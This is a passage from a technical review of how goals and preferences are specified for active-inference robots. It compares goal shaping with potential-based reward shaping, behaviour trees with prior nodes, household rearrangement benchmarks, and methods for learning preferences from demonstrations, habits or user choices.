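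Two other parts of the method kept the agents from failing more often. The agents combined each plan's expected free energy with its variational free energy, which was high for unfamiliar plans and made them less probable. For each possible move, they also added up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next, and chose the move with the highest total instead of following the most probable plan. Since the six successful plans all begin with a move down or to the right, these moves usually had the highest totals even when an unsuccessful plan was the most probable.

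The low risk of unfamiliar plans can also usefully encourage exploration, even without a separate term for information gain. An agent that tries such a plan learns where it leads, and the plan's risk then rises if it misses the goal. But a designer who wants the robot to explore would probably prefer to control this with an information-gain term than to rely on a side effect of how the preference treats uncertainty.

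Soft goals cause a different problem when combined with goal shaping. In this grid, an agent that knows the effects of its moves can predict exactly which tile it will be on, so no plan can match a preference spread over several tiles. Torresan and colleagues found that every plan's risk settled between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between plans that solved the task and plans that didn't. This is another consequence of matching a distribution instead of maximising its log-probability.

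Hard goals have a weakness that the experiment couldn't show, because every move worked as intended. If a robot's wheels slip on the first move and it then follows the path one step late, it misses the preferred tile at every step and has a total risk of 18.4, the same as if it had driven the wrong way. It can't catch up, because the preferred tile at each step is the farthest along the path that a robot that never slipped could be. With soft goals, being one tile behind would still score better than being three tiles away.

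### The comparison with reward shaping

Reinforcement learning has a similar technique called reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for progress towards the goal. Torresan and colleagues compare goal shaping to reward shaping, and liken hard goals to sparse rewards and soft goals to dense rewards, which guide the agent along the way.

Extra rewards can change which behaviour is best, just as a reward for every contact with the charger gave the dock robot a reason to keep backing off and returning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known faults of this kind to the form of the added reward. They propose a form that avoids them:

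$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are two successive states, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is a potential, a number that the designer assigns to each state. The potential might be higher the closer the robot is to the dock. When the robot moves closer it gains reward, and when it moves away it loses reward. Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

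$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The total added reward depends only on where the robot starts and ends, so driving in circles doesn't increase it. If runs have a finite length, the potential must also be zero in every state where a run can end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every route, and the best behaviour stays the same even if the designer chose a poor potential. Ng and colleagues also prove that with other kinds of added reward, the behaviour that maximises the new reward may do worse at the original task, unless the designer can assume more about that task.

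A preference for being in a certain state at a certain time adds a score when the robot arrives but subtracts nothing when it leaves, so it doesn't have this form. Suppose the dock is in a study with two doors. The route through the hall door reaches the dock 80 per cent of the time, and the route through the garden door 95 per cent. The designer assumes that the robot should use the hall door, and adds an intermediate preference of 0.92 for being at that door halfway through the run. As before, every other position has a preference of 0.01. The table gives the expected log preference of each route, excluding information gain.

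| | Hall door | Garden door |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the dock only | −0.99 | −0.31 |
| With a preference for the hall door halfway | −1.07 | −4.91 |
| With a potential of 4.5 at the hall door instead | −0.99 | −0.31 |

The intermediate preference makes the robot take the less reliable route. With $\gamma = 1$, the potential adds 4.5 when the robot reaches the hall door and subtracts 4.5 when it moves on, so the garden door remains the better choice. The guarantee for reward shaping therefore doesn't apply to goal shaping, even though both use intermediate goals.

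A designer could try to recover the guarantee by defining preferences over pairs of successive states, with log preferences that follow the formula for $F$. This would have made no difference to the agents in the grid, because they scored complete plans, and the added terms cancel over a complete plan. A potential helps an agent that learns from individual steps or looks only a few moves ahead, because that agent registers the gain before the later loss. Goal shaping can help a planner that scores complete plans because it changes how the planner ranks them, but it can also mislead the planner for the same reason.

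*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how researchers extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, written $\Phi(s,t)$. These are the closest counterpart to a preference for each time step, but they still depend on subtracting the earlier potential. The paper also describes a 2015 method meant to convert any added reward into a form that preserves the best behaviour, and a later study showing that the conversion could change that behaviour. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the guidance in current learning systems changes during training, so designers have to check whether the conditions of the proof still hold.

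When intermediate goals must be reached in order, the robot's current state may not show which ones it has already reached. For example, if a robot must collect a parcel from the kitchen before docking, its position in the hall doesn't show whether it has been to the kitchen. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the potential depend on all the states visited so far, and shows that the guarantee still holds. A designer who writes preferences over single states has to add the missing information to the state, for example by recording whether the robot is carrying the parcel.

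### Intermediate goals that wait for the robot

A fixed timetable works well in a grid where every move takes one step, but less well in a shop, where a robot can't know in advance how long it will take to reach a shelf or whether a customer will be in the way. A behaviour tree lets the robot move on to the next intermediate goal when it has reached the current one.

The program that runs a behaviour tree sends a signal, called a tick, from the root down through the branches at regular intervals. Each leaf either checks a condition or carries out an action, then reports its status as success, failure or running. There are two kinds of branching node. A sequence node ticks its children in order and stops if one fails. A fallback node ticks the next child only if the previous one has failed. To make the robot recover from a problem, the designer normally has to foresee it and write a fallback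 for it.

In *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution*, Pezzato, Corbato and colleagues (2023) added a leaf to behavior trees, called a prior node, that specifies a desired condition instead of an action. For example, it might set a preference for "holding the object". Active inference then selects an action that should make the condition true. If the robot is already holding the object, the leaf returns success and the tree continues without the robot picking anything up.

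To choose an action, the robot needs to know what each one requires and achieves. The designer supplies this information once for each skill:

| Action | What must be true first | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a location | nothing | the robot is there and can reach the object |
| Pick up the object | the object is within reach and the gripper is empty | the robot holds the object |
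| Place the object | the location is free | the object is at the location |
| Push an obstacle away | the gripper is empty | the location is free |
| Put the object on the robot's own plate | nothing | the gripper is empty |

The robot can also stay idle, which gives it six options. A planner that looked seven actions ahead would have to compare 279,936 sequences. The prior node avoids this by choosing one action at a time. If the chosen action can't start yet, the robot adds the missing condition to its preferences and chooses again. The tree gives its preferences a value of 1, and the robot gives missing conditions a value of 2 so that it deals with them first.

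### A box on the table

Pezzato and colleagues describe a robot that has to take a red cube from a crate and put it on a table. The robot can't see whether the table is free until it gets there. In one run it arrives with the cube in its gripper and finds a box in the way. The tree contains no instructions for this situation, so the robot works out what to do as follows:

1. The tree sets a preference for the cube being on the table. The robot selects "place", but the location isn't free, so it adds a preference for a free location.
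2. It selects "push", but this requires an empty gripper. It therefore adds a preference for not holding the cube.
3. It selects "put on plate", which has no requirements, and sets the cube down on its own plate.
4. It can now push the box away. Once the location is free, it removes the two preferences it had added.
5. The original preference for holding the cube applies again, so the robot picks the cube up from its plate and places it on the table.

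During the second step, the robot has a preference of 1 for holding the cube and 2 for an empty gripper. Pezzato, Corbato and colleagues (2020), in a preprint of the paper with the same title, define these values as log preferences rather than probabilities. The earlier formula converts them to probabilities of 0.27 for holding the cube and 0.73 for an empty gripper. The robot still has its original goal, but it puts the cube down because the temporary preference for an empty gripper is stronger.

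The temporary preferences are also intermediate goals, but the robot derived them from the requirements of its actions, so the designer didn't have to write them for this task. Pezzato and colleagues prove that this procedure eventually reaches the goal if the descriptions of the actions are correct, each action succeeds in finite time, and the robot can find a chain of actions that starts from its current situation. If it can't find one, the prior node reports failure and the rest of the tree has to handle it.

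The proof covers the logic of the plan, but a robot can still fail because an action is harder than its description suggests. For example, the only listed requirement for "push" is an empty gripper. If the box were too heavy to move, the robot could keep pushing it, because the description doesn't mention weight.

The designer can still put fixed safety rules in the tree. Pezzato and colleagues, for example, place a battery check before the task in a sequence. If the charge falls too low, the tree interrupts the task, whatever preferences the robot has added. The rule relies on the structure of the tree because, under active inference alone, a strong temporary preference could outweigh the preference for a full battery.

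### Six nodes instead of 27

Pezzato and colleagues tried the method on the table task in simulation, using a Panda arm on a wheeled base. They also used it on TIAGo, a real mobile robot, which fetched a product in a mock-up shop and put it on a shelf. Both robots used the same tree, with only the object and the locations changed. The paper explains individual cases in detail and links to videos but doesn't report success rates over repeated trials, so it shows that the method can work on a real robot but not how reliably.

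They also compared the size of the tree with two alternatives:

| Type of tree | Nodes written in advance | Can handle unforeseen problems | Designer can limit where the robot improvises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tree with written fallbacks | 27 | no | no |
| Tree that grows from one goal while the robot runs | 1 | yes | no |
| Tree with prior nodes | 6 | yes | yes |

The classical tree needs 27 nodes, made up of 12 branching nodes, eight conditions and seven actions. Pezzato and colleagues reduce this to six and describe the reduction as about 88 per cent, but it is 78 per cent. A tree grown from a single goal needs even fewer nodes, but they argue for six because the designer can keep a fixed plan where little can go wrong, such as driving to the shelf, and use prior nodes where many things can.

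The node count leaves out the work of describing the actions and writing rules that turn sensor readings into facts such as "the location is free". Pezzato and colleagues reply that a designer describes each skill only once and can reuse it in other tasks. That argument is reasonable for a robot with many tasks and few skills. In the 2020 preprint, they say that they designed the trees by hand, and that the robot tried actions in a preset order when several could achieve the same result.

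They also claim that the method copes better with noisy sensors, because the robot keeps a belief about each condition and doesn't react to every wrong reading. Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure that it holds an object, and a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time reports an empty gripper. Bayes' rule lowers the belief to 68 per cent, so the robot carries on. But the experiments used sensor models in which every reading is exact. With such a model, a single wrong reading should overturn the belief, so the experiments provide little support for the claim.

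It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from active inference. Pezzato and colleagues concede that a conventional planner combined with a filter for noisy readings could react about as quickly if it replanned often enough. The tree was shorter because it specified conditions instead of actions and the robot had a way to satisfy missing requirements. They argue for active inference because it uses the full probabilities of the states and doesn't require a complete description of the starting situation.

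### Household tasks with several levels of goals

*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, a July 2025 paper by Pezzato, Ozan Çatal and colleagues, divides tasks into more levels. The researchers used the Habitat benchmark, in which a simulated robot with a wheeled base and a seven-joint arm moves objects around furnished apartments. In their system, an action at one level becomes a preference at the level below.

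At the top, a model keeps track of whether the robot is at the place where it should pick up an object, at the place where it should put it down, or somewhere else. It also tracks whether the object is still in its original place, in the gripper or at its destination. From this it selects a skill, such as moving or picking. The lower levels turn that skill into movements. For a bowl on a counter, they work as follows:

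1. The top model selects "move". A navigation program finds a route and passes on its waypoints one at a time.
2. When the robot has arrived, the top model selects "pick". A second model chooses a direction from which to approach the bowl.
3. The pick skill passes a fixed sequence of targets to the controller. The arm unfolds, moves above the bowl, descends to grasp it, retreats and folds up again.
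4. The controller uses each target as an attractor prior for the arm or the base. It also pushes the robot's expected motion away from obstacles.
5. If the robot fails to grasp the bowl, the second model chooses another direction and tries again.

The controller moves the arm and base together, so the robot can drive closer when a target is beyond the arm's reach. This helps with a common problem in divided tasks, where one skill leaves the robot somewhere the next skill can't succeed. A robot that can move its base while reaching for a cup depends less on exactly where it stopped.

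The benchmark has three tasks. In TidyHouse, the robot moves five objects to new places. In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts another in. In SetTable, it takes a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge and puts both on a table. The table below compares the system with the best baseline, which used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each skill.

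| Task completed (per cent) | Active inference | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 72.5 | 71 |
| PrepareGroceries | 77 | 64 |
| SetTable | 50 | 29 |
| Average | 66.5 | 54.7 |

A stage of a task counts only if the robot has completed all the earlier stages, so small failure rates compound. TidyHouse has ten stages, five for picking up objects and five for putting them down. If every stage were equally difficult, a 72.5 per cent success rate on the whole task would mean that the robot completed about 97 per cent of the stages it attempted. SetTable has eight stages, because the robot also has to open and close the drawer and the fridge, and under the same assumption a 50 per cent success rate would mean about 92 per cent per stage.

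The researchers averaged the results over 100 episodes and report using five random seeds. The 1.5-point lead on TidyHouse is too small to matter, since chance could easily produce it even if they ran 500 episodes. The leads on the other two tasks are large enough to suggest a real difference.

That difference may not come from using preferences instead of rewards. The baseline carried out its skills in a fixed order without checking the results, while the active inference system could try again from another direction. The researchers didn't test their system without retries or add retries to the baseline. One system also used learned policies to produce each movement, while the other used routines that people had written.

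### What took the place of training

Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues emphasise that their system needs no offline training. The baseline trained on 6,400 episodes for each task, and each of its seven skills took 100 million simulation steps, or 700 million in total. The active inference system instead relied on the following information and design work:

| What the robot needed | Where it came from |
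|---|---|
| Starting position and destination of every object | the benchmark supplied the coordinates |
| Effects of each skill | researchers specified them in the top-level model |
| Movements within each skill | researchers wrote a fixed sequence of targets |
| Directions for approaching an object | researchers supplied a set, and the robot switched between them |
| Routes through the apartment | A*, a standard path-planning algorithm, used a floor map that the robot was given |
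| Whether a drawer or fridge was open | the simulator supplied the answer |
| Strength of the attractors and the distances to keep from obstacles | researchers chose the values by hand |
| Grasping | the simulator attached the nearest object within 15 centimetres to the gripper |

Some of these aids, such as the simplified grasping also used in earlier Habitat studies, were part of the benchmark and don't favour either system. But the researchers describe the floor map and the state of the drawers and fridges as privileged information, and say they intend to remove both.

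The fridge routine shows how much knowledge the targets contain. The robot grasps the handle and follows a circular path to open the door partway. It then withdraws its arm, reaches behind the door and pushes it fully open. After taking the object out, it drives to the left of the door and pushes it closed. A designer had to work out each stage, including the change from pulling to pushing. The robot uses active inference to reach the targets, but it doesn't discover the sequence itself.

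The system still built a three-dimensional map of obstacles from its cameras, selected the next skill, recovered from some failures and coordinated its arm and wheels on its own. The researchers tuned each skill over a handful of episodes, then tested the robot in layouts it hadn't encountered. The targets could transfer to a new kitchen because the researchers defined them relative to an object or a handle.

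The researchers therefore replaced a large amount of training with hand-written skills and a small amount of tuning. Whether this saves effort depends on the next task. To add a dishwasher, the designer of the baseline might need a new reward function and another 100 million simulation steps. The designer of the active inference system would have to write a routine for the door and the racks, and might need to revise it for a dishwasher that opens differently. The paper reports the baseline's training steps but not the hours spent writing and tuning the skills, so it doesn't show which approach takes less work overall.

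Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this work. One is to add another level of planning between the skills and the controller, which would let the robot move smoothly from one target to the next. The other is to learn the skills from demonstrations, so a person could open the fridge once or several times instead of writing down where the gripper should go.

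## Learning preferences instead of writing them

A robot that records a person opening a fridge can learn about the goal as well as the movement, because the recording shows which observations follow one another when the task goes well. Researchers have tried to learn preferences from such recordings and from several other sources, but every method still needs some human input.

| The robot learns from | What it learns | What people still supply |
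|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | which observation should come next | successful runs |
| Its own past | how often it has observed each outcome | a decision about what to count |
| Rewards | how desirable the earlier states are | a reward function |
| A person's choices between movements | how much each feature of a movement matters | a list of features, and the answers |

### Preferences from demonstrations

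A preference for the final outcome alone gives poor guidance in the mountain-car problem, where the car must first drive away from its goal. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, call a preference global if it stays the same at every moment. They replace it with a local preference, $\tilde p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t)$, a distribution over the next observation given the current one. A neural network learns this distribution from experts' runs. If experts at the bottom of the valley usually roll a little way up the left slope next, an agent at the bottom prefers to observe itself doing the same.

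The agent turns the preference into a reward for each step:

$$R_t = \ln \tilde p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) + \ln \frac{q(s_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1})}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

The first term is high when the agent reaches an observation that experts typically reach from the same starting point. The second estimates the information gain from that step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise the sum of these rewards.

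This makes the method a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Such inference is usually ambiguous because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, since it makes an expert's route to the dock as good as any other. Shin and colleagues claim that their reward avoids this ambiguity. The recordings do determine how often each observation follows another, but those frequencies describe the expert's behaviour without establishing what the expert was trying to achieve.

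The difference can mislead a robot. Suppose an expert steers the dock robot through a doorway in 40 runs and sometimes has to wait there for people to pass. The recordings contain 60 steps of waiting and 40 of driving on. After the doorway, the robot takes five steps to cross a cluttered stretch, and at each step the expert chooses equally often among three ways forward. Once the robot reaches the dock, it always stays there.

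| Step | Share in the recordings | Log preference |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the doorway | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Driving on from the doorway | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| One step through the clutter | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Staying at the dock | 1.00 | 0 |

Over ten steps, the log preferences add up to −5.1 for waiting in the doorway and −6.4 for driving to the dock. If we ignore information gain, the robot stays in the doorway, although every expert run ended at the dock. It drives to the dock only if the run lasts at least 13 steps. The expert varied the route because all three routes were acceptable, but the log preference penalises each route for being less predictable than waiting.

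Shin and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: the mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a two-link arm. They trained the preference on 5,000 pairs of successive observations and averaged the results over 50 runs. Agents with a learned local preference did better than agents with a hand-written global one, especially on the mountain car, where agents with the global preference learned little. The information term made no clear difference, though on the pole task agents without it learned faster at first, probably because the term is unreliable until the agent has a good model.

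The preference-learning method did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established way of learning from experts, on both the mountain car and the pole, and needed far fewer episodes. Behavioural cloning, another established method, learns to output the expert's action in each situation. Without any practice in the environment, it matched the preference-learning method on the mountain car and beat it on the pole. The experiments therefore give little reason to learn a preference if the robot can copy the expert's actions.

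A learned preference might still be useful when copying isn't possible. Training it requires only the expert's observations, so a robot could in principle learn from someone whose motor commands it can't record. It might also find new actions after a change to its motors or its load, whereas a cloned action could fail. Shin and colleagues didn't test either case. Their experts were trained reinforcement learning agents, so somebody had already written a reward function for each task. (Fujii and Murata recorded human demonstrations, but used them to teach their robot what its movements would do, and specified its goal with an image.)

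### Preferences from the robot's own past

An agent can also develop preferences without a demonstrator or a reward. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) introduces Pepper, a method in which the agent forms stronger preferences for outcomes it has observed more often.

Pepper keeps a count, $d_i$, for each outcome. Together the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible preference distributions. Every count starts at 1. After an episode in which outcome $i$ occurred $n_i$ times, the agent updates its count, and the average preference for that outcome is its share of the total:

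$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \alpha\, n_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[C(i)] = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much each observation adds to the counts. To plan, the agent draws a preference distribution from the Dirichlet distribution. The draws vary widely while the counts are small and become more alike as the counts grow, so the agent's preferences become firmer with experience.

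Suppose the dock robot is still bad at docking. In 100 runs it has reached the dock 10 times and ended elsewhere 90 times, without any collisions. With $\alpha = 1$, its preferences are now almost the reverse of those the designer originally wrote:

| Outcome | Count | Learned preference | Designer's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At dock | 11 | 0.107 | 0.90 |
| Elsewhere | 91 | 0.883 | 0.09 |
| Collision | 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

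A planner using the learned preferences steers away from the dock, which adds to the count for "elsewhere" and strengthens that preference. The robot would have to dock 81 more times in a row before it preferred the dock. If 20 of the 90 failures had been collisions, it would also prefer crashing to docking.

This is a reasonable model of a habit, which grows stronger through repetition whether or not it helps. Sajid and colleagues point out that such preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. A preference for the familiar may often help an animal, because it has survived the states it has been in most. But a robot is often assigned a task it has never done, so the desired outcome starts with the lowest possible count.

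Their experiments produced habits of this kind. They first trained agents' models to predict two simulated environments, then held the models fixed so that only the preferences could change. One environment was a grid of frozen tiles, holes and goals, with the reward removed. On a map that never changed, agents that learned preferences over states settled in a small area and became increasingly confident in their preference for it. When the map changed every 20 steps, the agents explored most. When it changed at every step, they returned to repetitive behaviour and headed straight for one of two favourite locations. Agents that learned preferences over types of tile tended to favour neutral tiles, because these covered most of the map.

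The other environment was a small room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, which the agents observed through a simulated camera. They developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. Grey filled much of what the agents could observe, so its count rose quickly, and a wall is also easy to predict.

A designer could prevent this drift by giving the desired outcome a high starting count. If the dock's count began at 1,000, its preference would still be 0.92 after the same 100 runs, but the designer would then have written the preference by hand. A person could instead approve each good run and have the robot count only those. The ten successful runs would give the dock a preference of 0.85 and the other two outcomes 0.08 each. The robot would aim for the dock but treat a collision as no worse than ending elsewhere, because approving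 good endings doesn't show which bad ones are worse.

Sajid and colleagues themselves advise against using Pepper where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, as with autonomous vehicles. They say precise preferences would then have to be established under supervision.

### Working back from a goal

A designer may know where a task should end but not how desirable each earlier state is. In *On efficient computation in active inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) offer two methods for this situation. One plans backwards from the goal without changing the preference, while the other extends the preference to earlier observations.

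The backward planner works through a table of scores:

1. At the last step before the deadline, it scores every action in every situation by how well the predicted outcome matches the goal.
2. It moves one step earlier and scores each action again, adding the average score of the actions that are likely to follow.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the present, then chooses an action that has a good score in the current situation.

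Inductive planning also works backwards, but it checks only whether each move is possible. This planner weighs outcomes by their probability, so a risky passage scores worse than a safe one. For 100 positions, four moves and 30 steps, the table has 12,000 entries, whereas comparing all sequences of moves would take about $10^{20}$ calculations. (The paper lists $10^3$ and $10^{18}$, which are lower than its own formulas give.)

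The preference always puts all its probability on the goal. If the designer hasn't specified the goal, the agent sets this preference the first time it reaches the goal, by storing what it observes there. Something in the environment must therefore signal that the agent has reached the goal.

The second method adapts Z-learning, a technique from control theory. It gives each observation a desirability, $c(o)$, and updates it after every move:

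$$c(o_t) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,c(o_t) + \eta\, e^{r_t}\, c(o_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step and $\eta$ is a learning rate that falls over time. An observation becomes more desirable if it leads to a desirable one. The agent then converts the desirabilities into preferences by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum.

Suppose a robot always drives from the kitchen to the hall and then to the dock, with a reward of −1 for each move. If the dock's desirability stays at 1, the hall's converges to $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and the kitchen's to $e^{-2} = 0.14$. The preferences are 0.51 for the dock, 0.27 for the hall and 0.22 for the kitchen. A robot in the kitchen can compare the rooms next to it and move to the hall without planning the rest of the route.

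However, the guidance weakens with distance. The log preference rises by 0.63 from the hall to the dock but by only 0.23 from the kitchen to the hall. Five moves from the dock, it rises by only about 0.01 per move. Making the preference proportional to $c$ itself would avoid this, because the log preference would then rise by 1 with every move.

Paul and colleagues tested both methods in grid mazes of 100, 400 and 900 tiles, many of them walls. In the harder versions, they added 25 per cent noise to the effects of moves and to the agent's observations. They compared the agents with the reinforcement learning methods Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly, and Dyna-Q, which also learns a model of the maze. All agents started without knowing how the maze worked, and the results cover 100 random seeds.

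The backward planner, which looked 80 steps ahead, performed about as well as Dyna-Q when the goal stayed in place. It did better when the goal moved every ten episodes, because it could replace its preference and keep what it had learned about the maze. The agent with learned desirabilities planned only one step ahead. It improved with practice and recovered from changes of goal faster than Q-learning, but it didn't match the backward planner. In early episodes, both active inference agents took longer to reach the goal than an agent that moved at random, because they were exploring.

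Spreading the preference over earlier states has a weakness when the goal moves. How desirable each state seems depends on where the goal was, so the agent has to correct many values that still draw it towards the old location. Paul and colleagues present the rule as a simpler way to set a preference, but it needs a reward at every step, so the designer still has to write a reward function. The rule only saves them from grading the intermediate states by hand.

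### Trade-offs that users specify

Many tasks have conflicting objectives. A robot emptying a dishwasher can put a glass jar on a high rack, which is quick but risky, or dry it by hand on the floor, which is slow but safe. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. There are usually many such plans, and the choice among them depends on what the user wants.

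Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues (2024), in *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference*, let the user state this as a bell curve over the total costs. The user writes the preference before the robot starts, and the robot learns what its actions cost. Each time it repeats the task, it does the following:

1. It finds plans that complete the task and obey fixed safety rules, written in a formal logic.
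2. It keeps those that appear to be Pareto optimal according to its current estimates of the costs.
3. It chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy, which combines the fit to the user's preference with what the robot would learn about the costs.
4. It carries out the plan, measures the costs and updates its estimates.

In one simulation, a Mars rover repeatedly had to collect and deliver a sample, with a preference centred on 90 minutes and 6 micrograys of radiation. By the third attempt, it had found only routes through sand, which meant it had to wash afterwards. By the 25th it had learned to avoid the sand, and by the 150th it usually chose the preferred trade-off between time and radiation. The researchers also trained a robot arm on the dishwasher task for 500 simulated attempts, with a preference for low risk over speed. The real arm then put a sturdy pitcher on the rack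 and dried the jar on the floor.

The width of the bell curve controls exploration. In 750 randomly generated grid worlds, a very wide curve made the robot choose among the plans almost at random, while a very narrow one made it settle on its preferred trade-off and learn little about the others. With a moderate width, the robot generally chose better plans than the comparison methods did, and also learned more about the alternatives.

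Some other methods choose a plan by measuring distances between sets of costs, so switching from minutes to seconds can change their choice. Amorese and colleagues avoid this by using a bell curve, provided the user also converts its mean and variance. A weighted sum of costs can avoid it too if the user converts the weights, but the user then has to work out how much a minute matters compared with a microgray. The bell curve's drawback is that it treats a cost below the target as a failure to match it. The rover's preference had a variance of 140 for time and 70 for radiation. Ignoring the small correlation between them, a plan that takes 60 minutes with 6.5 micrograys has a log preference 3.2 lower than one that takes 90 minutes with 6. The rover would take half an hour longer to avoid half a microgray, even if the user meant "at most 90 minutes". Choosing only among Pareto-optimal plans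 rules out the worst errors of this kind, since the rover never picks a plan when another is better on both costs, but it doesn't help here because each plan is better on one cost.

Amorese and colleagues describe the preference as intuitive, but they report no study in which users tried to write one.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Choosing between two movements may be easier than writing a mean and a covariance. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use such choices to fill gaps in demonstrations. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee might carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to the distance from a person, so the robot would learn a misleading value for that distance.

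The method represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot \phi$, such as the distance to the laptop or the tilt of the mug. An earlier technique sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. A language model helps identify the irrelevant ones from a description of the task. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones and sets the irrelevant weights close to zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements whose answers should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most. It can also explain which feature it is uncertain about and ask the person to focus on that.

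In two simulated scenes, the method's top-ranked movements earned 13.0 per cent more true reward than those from standard preference learning after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a scene where the teacher had neglected two features. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected starting estimates and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot identifies them incorrectly. In the simulations, such mistakes made the robot discard good estimates and start from worse ones.

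Explanations could also hurt learning. When only one feature was missing and every question directed attention to it, the simulated robot improved at first and then got worse. It learned that distance from the person mattered, but not how to balance this against avoiding the laptop.

The method doesn't use active inference, but much of it could carry over. If log preferences take the place of rewards, the odds that a person chooses movement A over movement B are

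$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \left(\frac{C(A)}{C(B)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the person answers. For the original dock preferences of 0.90 and 0.09, a person with $\beta = 1$ would choose the dock ten times as often as "elsewhere".

The method also works for a bell-curve preference if the robot treats a reading and its square as separate features. For a target grip of 2 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.5, the log preference for a reading $o$ is $8o - 2o^2$ plus a constant. The robot could learn the weights 8 and −2 from people's choices and calculate the target from them, as $8/(2 \times 2) = 2$. It would have to keep the weight on the square negative, because otherwise the curve wouldn't be a bell curve.

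Preference strength is harder to learn. The same ten-to-one odds could come from a person with $\beta = 2$ and a preference ratio of only 3.2, because 3.2 squared is about 10. From the answers alone, we can't tell a strong preference from a weak one that the person applies consistently. A reinforcement learning robot doesn't need this distinction, but an active inference robot may act or explore depending on the preference's strength, as in the example of the cup and the box. A designer could therefore learn the shape of the preference from questions about finished movements, but would still have to set its strength or find another way to measure it.

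The method also requires features that a person can understand. For example, the dishwashing robot could ask about time and risk, so the user would no longer have to write the bell curve. The method would be much harder to apply to preferences over a neural network's hidden states, because the robot couldn't tell the person which feature to focus on. Even with understandable features, the robot can only ask about those on its list. If a cat lives in the kitchen and the list doesn't include the distance to the cat, the robot can't learn a weight for that distance, however many questions the person answers.

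## How a preference can be wrong and how to detect it

A designer can get a preference wrong by leaving a feature such as the cat off the list, choosing a signal that something other than success can trigger, asking for an outcome the robot can't reach, or writing a preference that the robot satisfies by standing still. A preference that is merely too weak or too strong makes the robot explore too much or too little. Designers of reward functions make the same kinds of mistake, and Sajid and colleagues claim that active inference bypasses them.

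### The case for the claim

Sajid and colleagues start from the problem that good reward functions are hard to write. They ask, for example, whether an agent that controls a thermostat should earn a reward only for turning on the heating in winter. An agent with a poorly written reward function can learn the wrong behaviour. They propose replacing the reward with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes, which belong to the agent rather than its environment. The same outcome can then be good for one agent and bad for another, or good for one agent only some of the time. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) draws the same distinction, relating rewards to outcomes and treating preferences as an attribute of an agent's beliefs.

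Specifying goals as preferred observations helps when an environment supplies a bad reward signal, since the agent can ignore it. It helps less when one person designs the whole robot. If that person wrongly assumes that a closed charging contact always means a docked robot, the error is the same whether they put that assumption in a reward function or in the robot's model.

The claim is stronger if the agent learns its preferences, because the designer then doesn't have to write any. Sajid and colleagues tested this in a simulated frozen lake with nine tiles, one of which held a frisbee and another a hole. Agents without preset preferences came to prefer whatever they kept encountering. Some learned to seek the frisbee, while others repeatedly fell into the hole and learned to seek that. When an agent learned about the lake and its own preferences at the same time, it went straight to the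 hole after five trials.

Sajid and colleagues count an agent that seeks out holes as successful, provided that it learns and maintains a consistent set of behaviours. Almost no preference could be wrong by that standard, but someone who bought the robot to fetch frisbees would apply a different one. They concede that "ulterior motives" are clearly undesirable when the problem is to maximise a given reward. A designer who lets a robot learn its preferences from habit avoids writing the wrong goal, but gives up control over which goal the robot acquires.

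Sajid and colleagues also compared how agents handle uncertainty by swapping the frisbee and the hole five times during 500 episodes. The active inference agent averaged 98.9 out of 100, while three reinforcement learning agents scored between 64 and 66. The active inference agent recovered from a swap after one episode because its model included both arrangements. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent with explicit beliefs about the arrangement might do equally well.

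That agent was uncertain about where the frisbee was, but not about whether the frisbee was the right goal. An agent would need a different kind of model to be cautious about its designer's intentions. Paterson and colleagues' simulated arm comes closer because it estimates which objects a user wants it to touch, but it can consider only the objects on its list.

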